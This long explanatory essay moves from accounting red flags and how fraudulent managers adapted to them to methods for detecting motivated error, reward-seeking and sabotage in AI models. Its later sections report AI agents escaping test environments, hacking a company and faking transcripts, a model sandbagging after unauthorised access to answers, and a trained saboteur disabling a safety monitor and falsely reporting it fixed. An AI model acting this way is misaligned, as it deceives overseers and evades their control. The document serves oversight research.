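The estimated detection rate varied with the definition of fraud. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed and 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement releases. The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, but this includes some cases without false accounts, such as a company that hid price fixing from investors.

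The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Earlier research found no more restatements among its clients than among similar companies, despite the firm's reputation. The estimate is also uncertain because the companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody established intent. If suspicion of Andersen's clients led to more weak allegations as well as more discoveries, the true detection rate could be higher than the estimate.

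Undetected fraud makes the F-score's results harder to interpret. As a rough illustration, suppose the SEC caught 52% of the misstatements in Dechow and colleagues' sample. Besides the 494 known cases, about 456 would then be hidden among the company-years counted as honest. If the hidden misstatements resemble the known ones, a cutoff of 1 would flag about 313 of them, and the study would count these correct flags as false alarms. Counting them correctly would raise the chance that a flagged company-year is misstated from 0.7% to 1.3%.

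The hidden misstatements may instead look like ordinary accounts, which could be why nobody caught them. In that case the score would flag only about 166 of them, and it would catch 53% of all misstatements rather than 69%. We can't tell from the available data which assumption is closer to the truth, so the score could be better or worse than it appears.

A model trained on known cases may also learn what attracts the SEC's attention rather than what accompanies fraud. An otherwise average company has an F-score of 0.87 if it issued shares or debt that year and 0.31 if it didn't. Managers who need to raise money have a reason to inflate earnings, but Dechow and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC is also probably more likely to review companies that are raising it. Of the misstating companies, 14.7% were in the largest tenth by market value and only 5.1% in the smallest tenth, perhaps also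 because journalists and analysts watch large companies more closely.

The researchers doubt that this explains all their results, because the SEC learns of cases from many sources, including companies that correct their own accounts. Investigating a random sample of companies would test the flags more directly. But at a base rate of 0.37%, investigators would have to examine about 27,000 company-years to find 100 misstatements of the kind the SEC has pursued.

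## How manipulators adapted to known red flags

A manager who knows about a red flag can stop faking profits or fake them in a way the flag misses. Either way, fewer companies will show the flag, so a drop in flagged companies doesn't by itself mean that fraud has fallen.

### A manager with two ways to inflate profit

Suppose a manager can inflate reported profit by x million dollars through accounting entries, such as overestimating how much customers will pay, and by y million through real business decisions, such as cancelling research to save money this year. The expected cost to the manager, in thousands of dollars, is

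cost = αx² + βy².

This covers the chance of getting caught and any later harm to the company that the manager will have to deal with. The formula squares the amounts because large distortions are easier to notice and do more harm. At first α is 1 and β is 3. After researchers publish a flag for suspicious entries and auditors start using it, α rises to 3.

If the manager needs exactly $10 million to meet analysts' forecasts, the cheapest way to get it before the flag is $7.5 million through entries and $2.5 million through business decisions, which costs $75,000. After the flag, the cheapest way is $5 million through each, which costs $150,000. A manager who gains more than $150,000 from meeting the forecasts will still meet them, so the flag only moves $2.5 million of manipulation from entries to business decisions. A manager who gains between $75,000 and $150,000 will no longer try to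 meet them.

Suppose instead that the manager has no target, and each extra million of profit is worth $15,000 to the manager regardless of the total. This manager starts with the same mix and responds to the flag by cutting the entries to $2.5 million. The manager doesn't change the business decisions, because the flag hasn't made them more attractive.

| Manager | Entries after the flag | Business decisions after the flag | Total (was $10 million) |
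|---|---|---|---|
| Has a target worth more than $150,000 | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Has a target worth $75,000 to $150,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gains $15,000 per million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

Even a flag that made false entries impossible would raise the cost of reaching the target to only $300,000. Managers with more than that at stake would get the whole $10 million through business decisions. Their shareholders could end up worse off, because years of lost research are harder to recover than a false entry is to correct.

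In this model, α rises because auditors act on the flag, so publishing it has no effect if nobody uses it. The model also assumes that auditors look only at entries. If the flag prompted them to investigate the whole company and both costs tripled, reaching the target would cost $225,000, more managers would give up, and none would have a reason to switch.

### From accounting entries to business decisions

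The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the scandals at Enron and other companies. Top executives had to certify their companies' accounts and could be required to return incentive pay after serious misreporting. The Act matters in the model because it increased the penalties managers faced for false entries, though it wasn't itself a red flag.

In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) examined 87,217 company-years from 1987 to 2005. They used the modified Jones model to estimate abnormal accruals, their measure of manipulation through accounting entries. For manipulation through business decisions, they looked for production costs, cash flow and discretionary spending that were unusual for a company's sales and industry. High production can be a sign of manipulation because making more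 goods than a factory can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units, which lowers the recorded cost of each unit sold and raises reported profit.

Abnormal accruals grew by 0.3% of assets a year over the whole period. They were 2.7% of assets above that trend in 2000 and 2001, and 1.5% below it after the Act. Production costs rose to 3.2% of assets above trend after the Act, while discretionary spending fell to 1.1% below. One would expect both changes if managers had switched methods.

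In the two-channel model, only managers with a target to meet switch from accruals to business decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked separately at companies that had narrowly avoided a loss, narrowly matched or beaten the previous year's profit, or met analysts' forecasts with no more than a cent per share to spare. After the Act, these companies relied less on accruals and more on business decisions than similar companies had before it. The researchers also cite a 2005 survey in which 80% of respondents said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

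The evidence for a switch has several weaknesses. The study's combined index of real manipulation was already well above trend in 2000 and 2001, before the Act, and rose only slightly further afterwards. The index also adds its three components together, so a cut in research spending lowers it, even though it is meant to detect such cuts. Production costs and discretionary spending are easier to interpret separately, and neither showed signs of extra manipulation before the Act. But companies that narrowly met their targets scored lower on the index than other companies, both before and after 2002, which is odd if they were the ones manipulating.

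Changes in executives' pay might also explain the fall in accruals. Stock options reached about 45% of top executives' pay in 2001 and then became less important. Once Cohen and colleagues took pay into account, accruals in 2000 and 2001 were no longer unusually high. Managers with fewer options gain less from inflating profit, so some might have stopped even without the Act. The researchers don't attribute the changes to the Act alone, and they also mention bad publicity and greater vigilance by investors and regulators.

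Later studies disagree about the switch. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) replicates the original study with mixed success. It supports many of the original conclusions, but finds that the opposing trends depended on some research design choices and that the tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* covers 1996 to 2018 and finds that companies reduced both kinds of manipulation soon after the Act. Real manipulation stayed lower, but accrual manipulation eventually returned to its earlier level. By contrast, *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* finds that real manipulation increased, that it reduced companies' value, and that investors were slow to notice.

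There is therefore stronger evidence that accrual manipulation fell soon after 2002 than that managers switched to manipulating earnings through business decisions. If both kinds of manipulation fell, the Act may have made both harder or riskier, or managers may have had less to gain. Accrual manipulation later returned, which suggests that the deterrent weakened.

### Words chosen for machine readers

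Companies can change the wording of a report far more easily than they can change a business decision. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a dictionary of words that count as negative in financial writing, which investors could use to score companies' reports by computer. Automated analysis was becoming important. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016.

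*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the publication of the dictionary to test whether companies wrote differently for machine readers. The study compared how much the share of negative words changed at companies with many machine readers and at companies with few. For example, if negative words fell from 2% to 1.5% of the text in the first group and from 2% to 1.9% in the second, the estimated effect of machine readers would be a drop of 0.4 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes any change that affected both groups equally.

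Companies with many machine readers reduced their measured negativity more than companies with few. Their managers also sounded more positive and excited to software that analyses speech. Cao and colleagues used the 2018 release of BERT, a language model, as a second event to study. They found that the effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance, which had more to gain from a favourable score, and at companies with less risk of lawsuits, which had less to lose.

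Companies whose reports were heavily downloaded may have used milder words after 2011 for another reason, such as recovering sooner from the financial crisis and having less bad news to report. That wouldn't easily explain why the risk of lawsuits mattered. Choosing milder words isn't fraud, and a person reading the whole report might still find the bad news. The study is most useful for showing when companies adapt, since those with few machine readers had access to the same dictionary but changed less.

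### The missing 4s

Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so 22.4 cents becomes 22 and 22.5 cents becomes 23. A manager whose figure ends in .4 needs only another tenth of a cent per share to report a full cent more, which is $100,000 of profit for a company with 100 million shares.

*Quadrophobia* (Malenko, Grundfest and Shen, 2022) found that the digit 4 appears too rarely in the tenths place of companies' earnings per share, measured in cents. It should appear about 10% of the time, but it appeared only 8.5% of the time from 1980 to 2013, according to Davis Polk's *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated*. The shortage was greater when rounding up would let a company meet analysts' expectations and when executives' pay depended more on the share price.

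When a company loses money, its manager's incentive is roughly reversed. A loss of 22.4 cents per share rounds to 22 and a loss of 22.5 rounds to 23, so the manager wants the lower digit. In the *Online Appendix for "Quadrophobia"*, the tenths-of-a-cent digit is 4 in 10.3% of losses and 5 in 9.6%. Low digits are somewhat more common in losses generally, perhaps because many losses are small, but the largest drop between neighbouring digits from 1 to 9 is between 4 and 5, where rounding changes the result.

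In the appendix, the researchers also examined how managers round up. Companies with fewer 4s had higher working capital accruals, which managers can adjust after calculating the quarter's earnings. Having fewer 4s was not linked to unusual production, cash flow or spending. Managers can't easily cut research or offer discounts in the few days before they announce their results, so switching to those methods would be difficult.

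A missing 4 is weak evidence of manipulation by any one company. The researchers flag companies that have gone several profitable quarters without a 4, but an honest company with a 10% chance of a 4 each quarter would go ten quarters without one 35% of the time. Flagged companies had about a 1.6% chance of a misstatement that began within five years and led to SEC enforcement, compared with 1.4% for others. A missing 4 still predicted enforcement after the researchers controlled for the variables behind the M-score and F-score, so it adds some information to those scores.

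The pattern became public in 2010, when the Wall Street Journal reported an early version of the research. AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number* describes what followed. The newspaper found that Dell hadn't reported a single 4 between 1988 and 2006. Dell restated several years of accounts in 2007 and settled SEC charges in 2010. In 2018 the newspaper reported that the SEC had asked at least ten companies about adjustments that might have raised their earnings per share. The SEC brought its first two cases from this initiative in 2020 and a third in 2021. Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings* points out that such adjustments can be legal, so an SEC inquiry may find nothing improper.

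A company can now check itself before the SEC does, and AlixPartners recommends doing so. A company that finds no 4s could stop making the adjustments, or let a 4 stand in a quarter when the extra cent doesn't matter. One 4 in ten quarters is enough to avoid being flagged. Knowledge Problem's *How to Fake Sincerity in Reporting Quarterly Results*, a blog post about the research, anticipated this and advised suspicion of any company that suddenly began reporting 4s all the time. Checking whether 4s became more common after 2010 would test this directly, but the appendix's analysis of rounding methods combines the years before and after the publicity.

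### Choosing how to file

Some adaptations change how the company reports its figures but not the figures themselves. A company that discovers a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, has to restate its accounts. It can correct an immaterial error with a less conspicuous revision. Managers help decide whether an error is material.

These revisions have outnumbered restatements in recent years. In a 2023 study described by Cao and Wu (2025) in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Fraud Risk*, Thompson found that 29% of revisions met at least one criterion for a material error. These suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely when managers could lose pay over a restatement. The effect was especially strong when the company could reclaim pay without proving misconduct, and when the correction greatly reduced an earlier year's profit.

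An error that meets one criterion for materiality may reasonably be judged immaterial overall. Companies that can reclaim pay may also have better controls, find more small errors and so publish more revisions. But better controls wouldn't explain why the result depends on whether the company has to prove misconduct to reclaim pay. If managers are avoiding restatements, they are also distorting the evidence used to test red flags, because researchers who study restatements will count a misstatement that a company quietly revises as honest accounting.

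Companies can also supply less detail. American companies attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their reports so that software can find and compare them. A company with something to hide might use fewer tags to make the accounts harder to analyse, or more tags to bury the problem. Liu, Haislip and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Corporate Financial Misconduct and Accounting Reporting Complexity*, using 7,687 company-years from 2016 to 2021. They estimated the risk of misconduct with the Benford score, which measures how far the leading digits in a company's accounts depart from a pattern common in natural data, in which about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9.

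Companies in the riskiest quarter used about 4% fewer tags than others, and the gap widened to about 5% after companies adopted a format that lets readers click on a tagged figure in an ordinary web browser. The typical report had about 400 tags, so the difference is around 15 to 20 tags. Riskier companies also made fewer tagging errors. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effort to avoid attention, but a company with fewer tags also has fewer chances to make a mistake.

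A more serious rival explanation is that a company with simple accounts would tend to have both a higher Benford score and fewer tags, even if it did nothing wrong. The score averages the differences between the actual and expected shares of the nine leading digits, and chance makes these differences larger when there are fewer figures. Honest accounts with 100 independent figures would score about 0.024 on average, not far below the sample's average of 0.027. The researchers adjusted for size and the number of business segments, but this only partly solves the problem. They found a similar 4% difference using the M-score, which doesn't depend on leading digits but flags many honest companies. No misconduct was proven at any of the companies, so this is the weakest evidence on adaptation.

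### Checks that managers can't predict

Auditors can cause a similar shift by always checking the same places. Suppose a manager can gain 3 by misstating receivables or 1 by misstating a lower-risk account, and loses 4 if caught. The auditor has time to check only one account, and a check finds any misstatement in it. If the auditor always checks receivables because they carry more risk, the manager will misstate the other account and never get caught.

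The auditor can prevent both misstatements with the same amount of work by checking receivables 60% of the time and the quieter account 40% of the time, at random. The manager's average result is then

receivables: 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2

quieter account: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0.

Bowlin (2011) ran a laboratory experiment in which people played auditors and managers. The auditors tended to concentrate on accounts that looked risky, which left the other accounts open to manipulation.

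Random checks work here because the penalty is large compared with the gain. In this example, each quiet account needs at least a 20% chance of a check, so covering ten accounts would take two checks a year. The method also fails if the manager learns the auditor's choice in advance. The backchecks in Gujarat avoided this because they were unannounced. The IAASB's fraud standard similarly requires auditors to include some procedures the company won't expect.

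### The M-score's record after publication

The M-score is the main evidence that a red flag can keep working after it becomes public. It has been public since the 1990s, and courses for fraud examiners and financial analysts now teach it. In *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, Beneish (2023) describes a very good 20-year record of predicting cases outside the data used to develop the score, and estimates that it would classify about 83% of companies correctly.

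That percentage is less informative than it sounds. Beneish's comparison of fraud models covers about 310 fraudulent companies and 136,000 honest observations, so a rule that never flagged anyone would be right more than 99% of the time. The relevant test is whether the score's likelihood ratio fell after managers could learn about the score, but the comparison doesn't show this because it combines data from 1979 to 2016.

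Beneish also gives individual examples. The score flags companies above −1.78. Satyam, an Indian technology company, scored 0.70 on its 2007 accounts and admitted in January 2009 that it had falsely inflated its profits for years. Wirecard, a German payments company, scored −1.16 on its 2017 accounts, and its share price collapsed in June 2020. But the score missed WorldCom, which scored −2.65 in 2001, in the middle of one of the largest American accounting frauds, and the British construction company Carillion, which scored −2.11 in 2016. Satyam's score also fell just below the cutoff in 2008, to −1.84. The examples show that the score could still identify major frauds long after its publication, but not how often it did, because Beneish chose them to illustrate successes and failures.

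### Why some flags last

One possible reason is that managers can't easily fake a good M-score. Double-entry bookkeeping makes it harder, because invented revenue also has to appear somewhere else in the accounts. For example, a company with $100 million of annual sales whose customers owe it $20 million takes 73 days on average to collect its money. If the manager invents $10 million of sales on credit, sales rise to $110 million and receivables to $30 million, and the collection time rises to about 100 days.

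The manager could avoid this by recording the other side of the entry as equipment. Collection time would then look normal, but profit would still exceed cash flow by an extra $10 million, which would raise the accruals that the M-score also measures. Claiming to have received the cash would avoid both signs, but the manager would then need to deceive anyone who checked with the bank, as Wirecard did for years with balances that didn't exist.

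The constraint is looser for a large company. WorldCom's accruals were only 2.5% of its assets in 2001, so an entry worth billions of dollars can still look ordinary relative to a company's size. A manager who knows the formula could also keep each year's manipulation small enough to stay below the cutoff. The score would then miss the fraud but still limit its size, and a count of detected cases would leave out that benefit.

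The M-score may also have lasted because few manipulators had reason to look at it. Large audit firms were reluctant to use it, so a high score often had no consequences. Consequences mattered for other flags too. The method behind the modified Jones model has been public since 1991, yet abnormal accruals kept rising for a decade and fell only when the penalties increased. Companies changed their vocabulary most when many machines read their reports.

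But some investors use the M-score, so managers have had some reason to avoid a high one. Researchers could estimate how many did so by checking whether unusually many companies score just below −1.78, as Malenko and colleagues looked for missing 4s just below the rounding point. If managers were aiming to score just below the cutoff, companies with more M-score users among their investors should be more likely to score there.

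| Sign | What it costs to change | Who acts on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | Almost nothing | Investors' software | Companies with many machine readers used fewer |
| Missing 4s | Letting one 4 stand | The SEC | Cases followed, but the effect on the digits is unclear |
| Restatements | Calling an error immaterial | Companies that reclaim pay | Suspect revisions were more common where pay was at risk |
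| Abnormal accruals | Giving up profit or finding it elsewhere | Regulators and auditors | Fell after 2002; one study finds that they later recovered |
| M-score | Keeping several related figures plausible | Some investors, few auditors | Still flagged major frauds decades later |

Red flags lasted longer when managers couldn't remove them without giving up some of the false profit or creating a discrepancy elsewhere, especially in records kept by someone outside the company. A flag that nobody acts on can stay accurate for years, so its past accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work once managers have something to lose by showing it.

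## External indicators of motivated error in AI models

To detect motivated error in AI models, developers can look for signs that are as hard to remove as the accounting red flags that remained useful. Unlike auditors, developers can also run stake reversals, in which they change which answer benefits the model and check whether its answer changes.

### Reversing what the model thinks its grader rewards

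Reinforcement learning trains a model on a grader's scores. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries only to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

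Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly with capable models, because they may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore used further training to give the model a belief about what the grader prefers. They trained it on about 4,600 documents written by a language model, including news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the belief was true. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

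Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. A model that learns of the grader's taste and adopts it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users share the taste. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues solved this by giving the grader and a rival, such as the developer, opposite preferences. They trained two copies of the model on mirror-image sets of documents and compared how often each copy showed a behaviour f:

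gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer doesn't − rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The researchers first used harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, because the training did move the gap toward users, but the result suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute size.

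A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader, although the trend was mixed on some tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law, the gap changed much less. The later snapshots were therefore more sensitive to the grader in particular.

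The test most relevant to motivated error was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
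| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A comparison with the unaltered model would not have revealed this dependence. The late snapshot broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any documents. It had apparently been acting on that assumption already, so only the reversed belief changed its behavior enough to show the dependence. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Subtracting the rate for one set from the rate for the other removes that shared effect.

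A gap can be a false alarm if the documents about one party are more believable than those about the other. That can't explain why the gap grew, because every snapshot received the same documents. A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour, so a zero on a new model might just mean that the model didn't adopt the beliefs. They also had to assume that the extra training changed nothing else about the model. Their evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

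A model could defeat the test by recognizing that the belief was implanted. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of this, but they doubt that the method will keep working on more capable models. The method is also expensive because it requires training 36 versions of each o3 snapshot. It measures a tendency of the model but doesn't show which answers that tendency affected.

### Sorting individual answers

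A paired test needs fewer resources and can label individual answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the text that marked one option as correct. If the hint points to B, the main possibilities are as follows.

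| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

A reviewer who sees only the hinted run can recognise a resistant answer, because it contradicts the hint, but cannot tell a motivated answer from an aligned one. Both choose the hinted answer, B, and both may include a reasonable argument for it that never mentions the hint. They differ in what the model would have answered without the hint, and the reviewer has no record of that without a second run.

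Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer at random, so some switches labelled as motivated could be accidental. But accidental switches would often land on options the hint didn't favour, and Mirtaheri and Belkin found few of those. Models switched most on common-sense questions and least on algebra problems, where a wrong answer is harder to argue for.

The label covers more than motivated error. The researchers hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one, so a model that switched from a wrong answer to the right one also counts as motivated. Following a hint can also be sensible when it comes from an expert. The model had no clear reward for following the hint, so the experiment measures the influence of a suggestion more directly than the influence of a stake. A developer could use the same design to measure the influence of a stake by replacing the hint with a sentence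 about what the model gains from answering B.

### Reading internal activity

Running every task twice is impractical in ordinary use, and an agent can't repeat an action such as sending an email just for comparison. Mirtaheri and Belkin used the labels from their paired runs to train probes, which then classified single answers using the model's activations. They kept only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

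They compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the whole chain of thought and judged whether the hint had determined the answer. A probe applied to the activations before the model had written any reasoning separated motivated from aligned answers about as well as GPT-5 nano did. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, by a wide margin for two of the models and a smaller one for Llama 3.1 8B. A more capable model in GPT-5 nano's place might have narrowed the gap. An earlier study of a single model, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, also found that probes could detect whether an answer had depended on a hint.

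The early probe is far from decisive. Its AUROC for distinguishing motivated answers from all others, including resistant ones, ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

Probes also give false positives when they detect a thought that didn't affect the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a second kind of probe to identify which option the hint had favoured. For two of the models, it was right more than 86% of the time, and it remained accurate when the model had ignored the hint. In an example from Qwen3 8B, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle and returned to 95% by the end. A developer who found the hint in the activations would know the model had registered it, but would need the paired runs to know whether it had affected the answer.

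Another way to check is to alter the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented its grader internally without writing about it. Suppressing that representation during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which is good evidence that the representation contributed to the behaviour.

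Probes can also detect cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a pattern of activity that accompanies reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers found the pattern using simple, made-up code examples. To learn what it represented, they searched ordinary internet text for passages that strongly triggered it, and found some about computer chips designed to excel at speed tests and a program that cheated by hiding information. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by monitors reading the chain of thought, and generalized well beyond their training examples. The company sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

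A probe can detect only patterns that someone has already labelled. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One network turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

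Both networks begin as copies of the model under review, so they could share its aims, as a self-critic could. The reward partly addresses this problem. The copy that writes the description scores well only if the description contains enough information to rebuild the activations, so leaving something out lowers its score. The reduction could be small if the omitted thought makes up a small part of the activations, and nothing in the training directly rewards a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods.

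Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence. Such tools matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could become less effective as the technology develops.

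### Comparing errors with a baseline

A developer can also look for motivated error without examining a model's internals, by checking whether the model's errors favour it more often than they would if it had no stake in the outcome. This sign test needs an estimate of that baseline, which another model can provide. Suppose a model scores test results that will decide whether its developer retrains it, and 160 of its 200 errors (80%) favour it. If a second model with no stake in the outcome makes 110 of its 200 errors (55%) in the same direction, the material itself seems to account for that 55%, and the remaining 25 percentage points need another explanation.

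A difference between the two models might not come from bias, since the first model may be worse at recognising a certain kind of failure. The comparison can also miss a real bias if both models share it. Running the first model on similar tasks where it has no stake avoids the first problem, but the tasks have to be equally difficult.

In a small experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. A reviewer who saw only the second score might have thought the model didn't know the subject. The researchers traced the errors to the model's internal mechanism for refusing harmful requests. Turning down a single feature of that mechanism restored accuracy to 93%.

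This is an important kind of false alarm. The errors depended on what the user would do with the answer, but developers train models to avoid harm. A test for motivated error can show that an answer depends on a consideration without showing that the consideration is bad. The developer might still prefer the model to refuse openly.

To keep its errors balanced, a model would have to make fewer errors that favour it or more that hurt it. It could lose less by adding the unfavourable errors where little depends on them. Weighting each error by its consequences would make that harder.

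Small biases also take a lot of data to detect. If a model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks but deliberately succeeds at only 75% when success would work against its aims, the developer needs about 1,100 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Comparing claims with logs and outcomes

False claims take much less data to catch when they can be checked against a record. If an agent reports that it ran the tests but the log contains no test run, one case can be enough to show that the claim was wrong. The agent may still have made an honest mistake, such as losing track of a long task, or the log may be incomplete.

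The comparison works only if the agent can't edit the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence available to the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, whose staff spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer, which didn't exist, would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it small-scale, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

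That 7% is therefore a minimum that excludes any undetected cases. A developer can make tampering easier to detect by sending a second copy of each log to a machine the agent can't reach. Any difference between the copies would be hard to explain as an honest mistake. Even failed attempts to alter the log are informative, because an agent with nothing to hide rarely needs to change the record of its work.

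OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. The incident therefore isn't evidence that reading transcripts is useless.

Outcomes are harder to fake than logs, but a model can still choose which outcome to produce. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A check for suspiciously good results would have missed this case, but a record of the files the model opened would have exposed the unauthorised access.

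### Blind audits

A developer can test how well several indicators work together by hiding models known to make motivated errors among models that don't. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model for this purpose on documents about what reward models prefer, and it then acted in line with those preferences. They used it in a blind auditing game, in which auditors investigate a model without knowing what its makers trained it to do.

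Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used the same format to test Anthropic's own audits. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur changed the monitor's functions so that they no longer checked for anything, then told the user that the service was fixed.

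For each audit, an automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, scored them and wrote a summary. A researcher who had done similar work on real releases then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. For example, if 21 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct instead of 3, the average rises by only 0.07. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

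The choice of baseline mattered here too. The benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because of their extra training, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released model on their average scores, but so would both innocent models. Only one saboteur stood out when the benign versions were the baseline.

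Three successes out of three are also weaker evidence than they seem. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. These saboteurs were easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide from an audit and all of them sometimes sabotaged work openly.

A model that sabotages more carefully might do slightly poor work that looks like honest error, so that no single transcript would look suspicious. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors would then have to examine average performance, which their automated auditor doesn't yet do effectively. An audit needs both to read the worst transcripts and to compare averages, because each method catches a different kind of sabotage. A model could evade either method by recognising the audit and behaving well until it ends.

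### What a flag means when sabotage is rare

Three of the five models in that audit were saboteurs, but saboteurs are probably far rarer among models in use. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI placed them in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company, sometimes working on research that threatened their own continued operation. It found no spontaneous sabotage. The model that judged the transcripts flagged some cases, but human reviewers attributed all of them to the judge's errors.

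Every flag was therefore false, as one should expect from even a good judge when there is little or nothing to find. The true rate of sabotage could still be above zero. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none of the 297.

That leaves a wide range of possible sabotage rates, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the rate. If a judge catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of honest work, about 48% of its flags are correct when the model sabotages 1 task in 100, but fewer than 1% are correct when it sabotages 1 in 10,000. AISI's results are compatible with both rates, so the overseer can't tell how likely a flag from this judge is to be correct without examining a sample of flagged cases.

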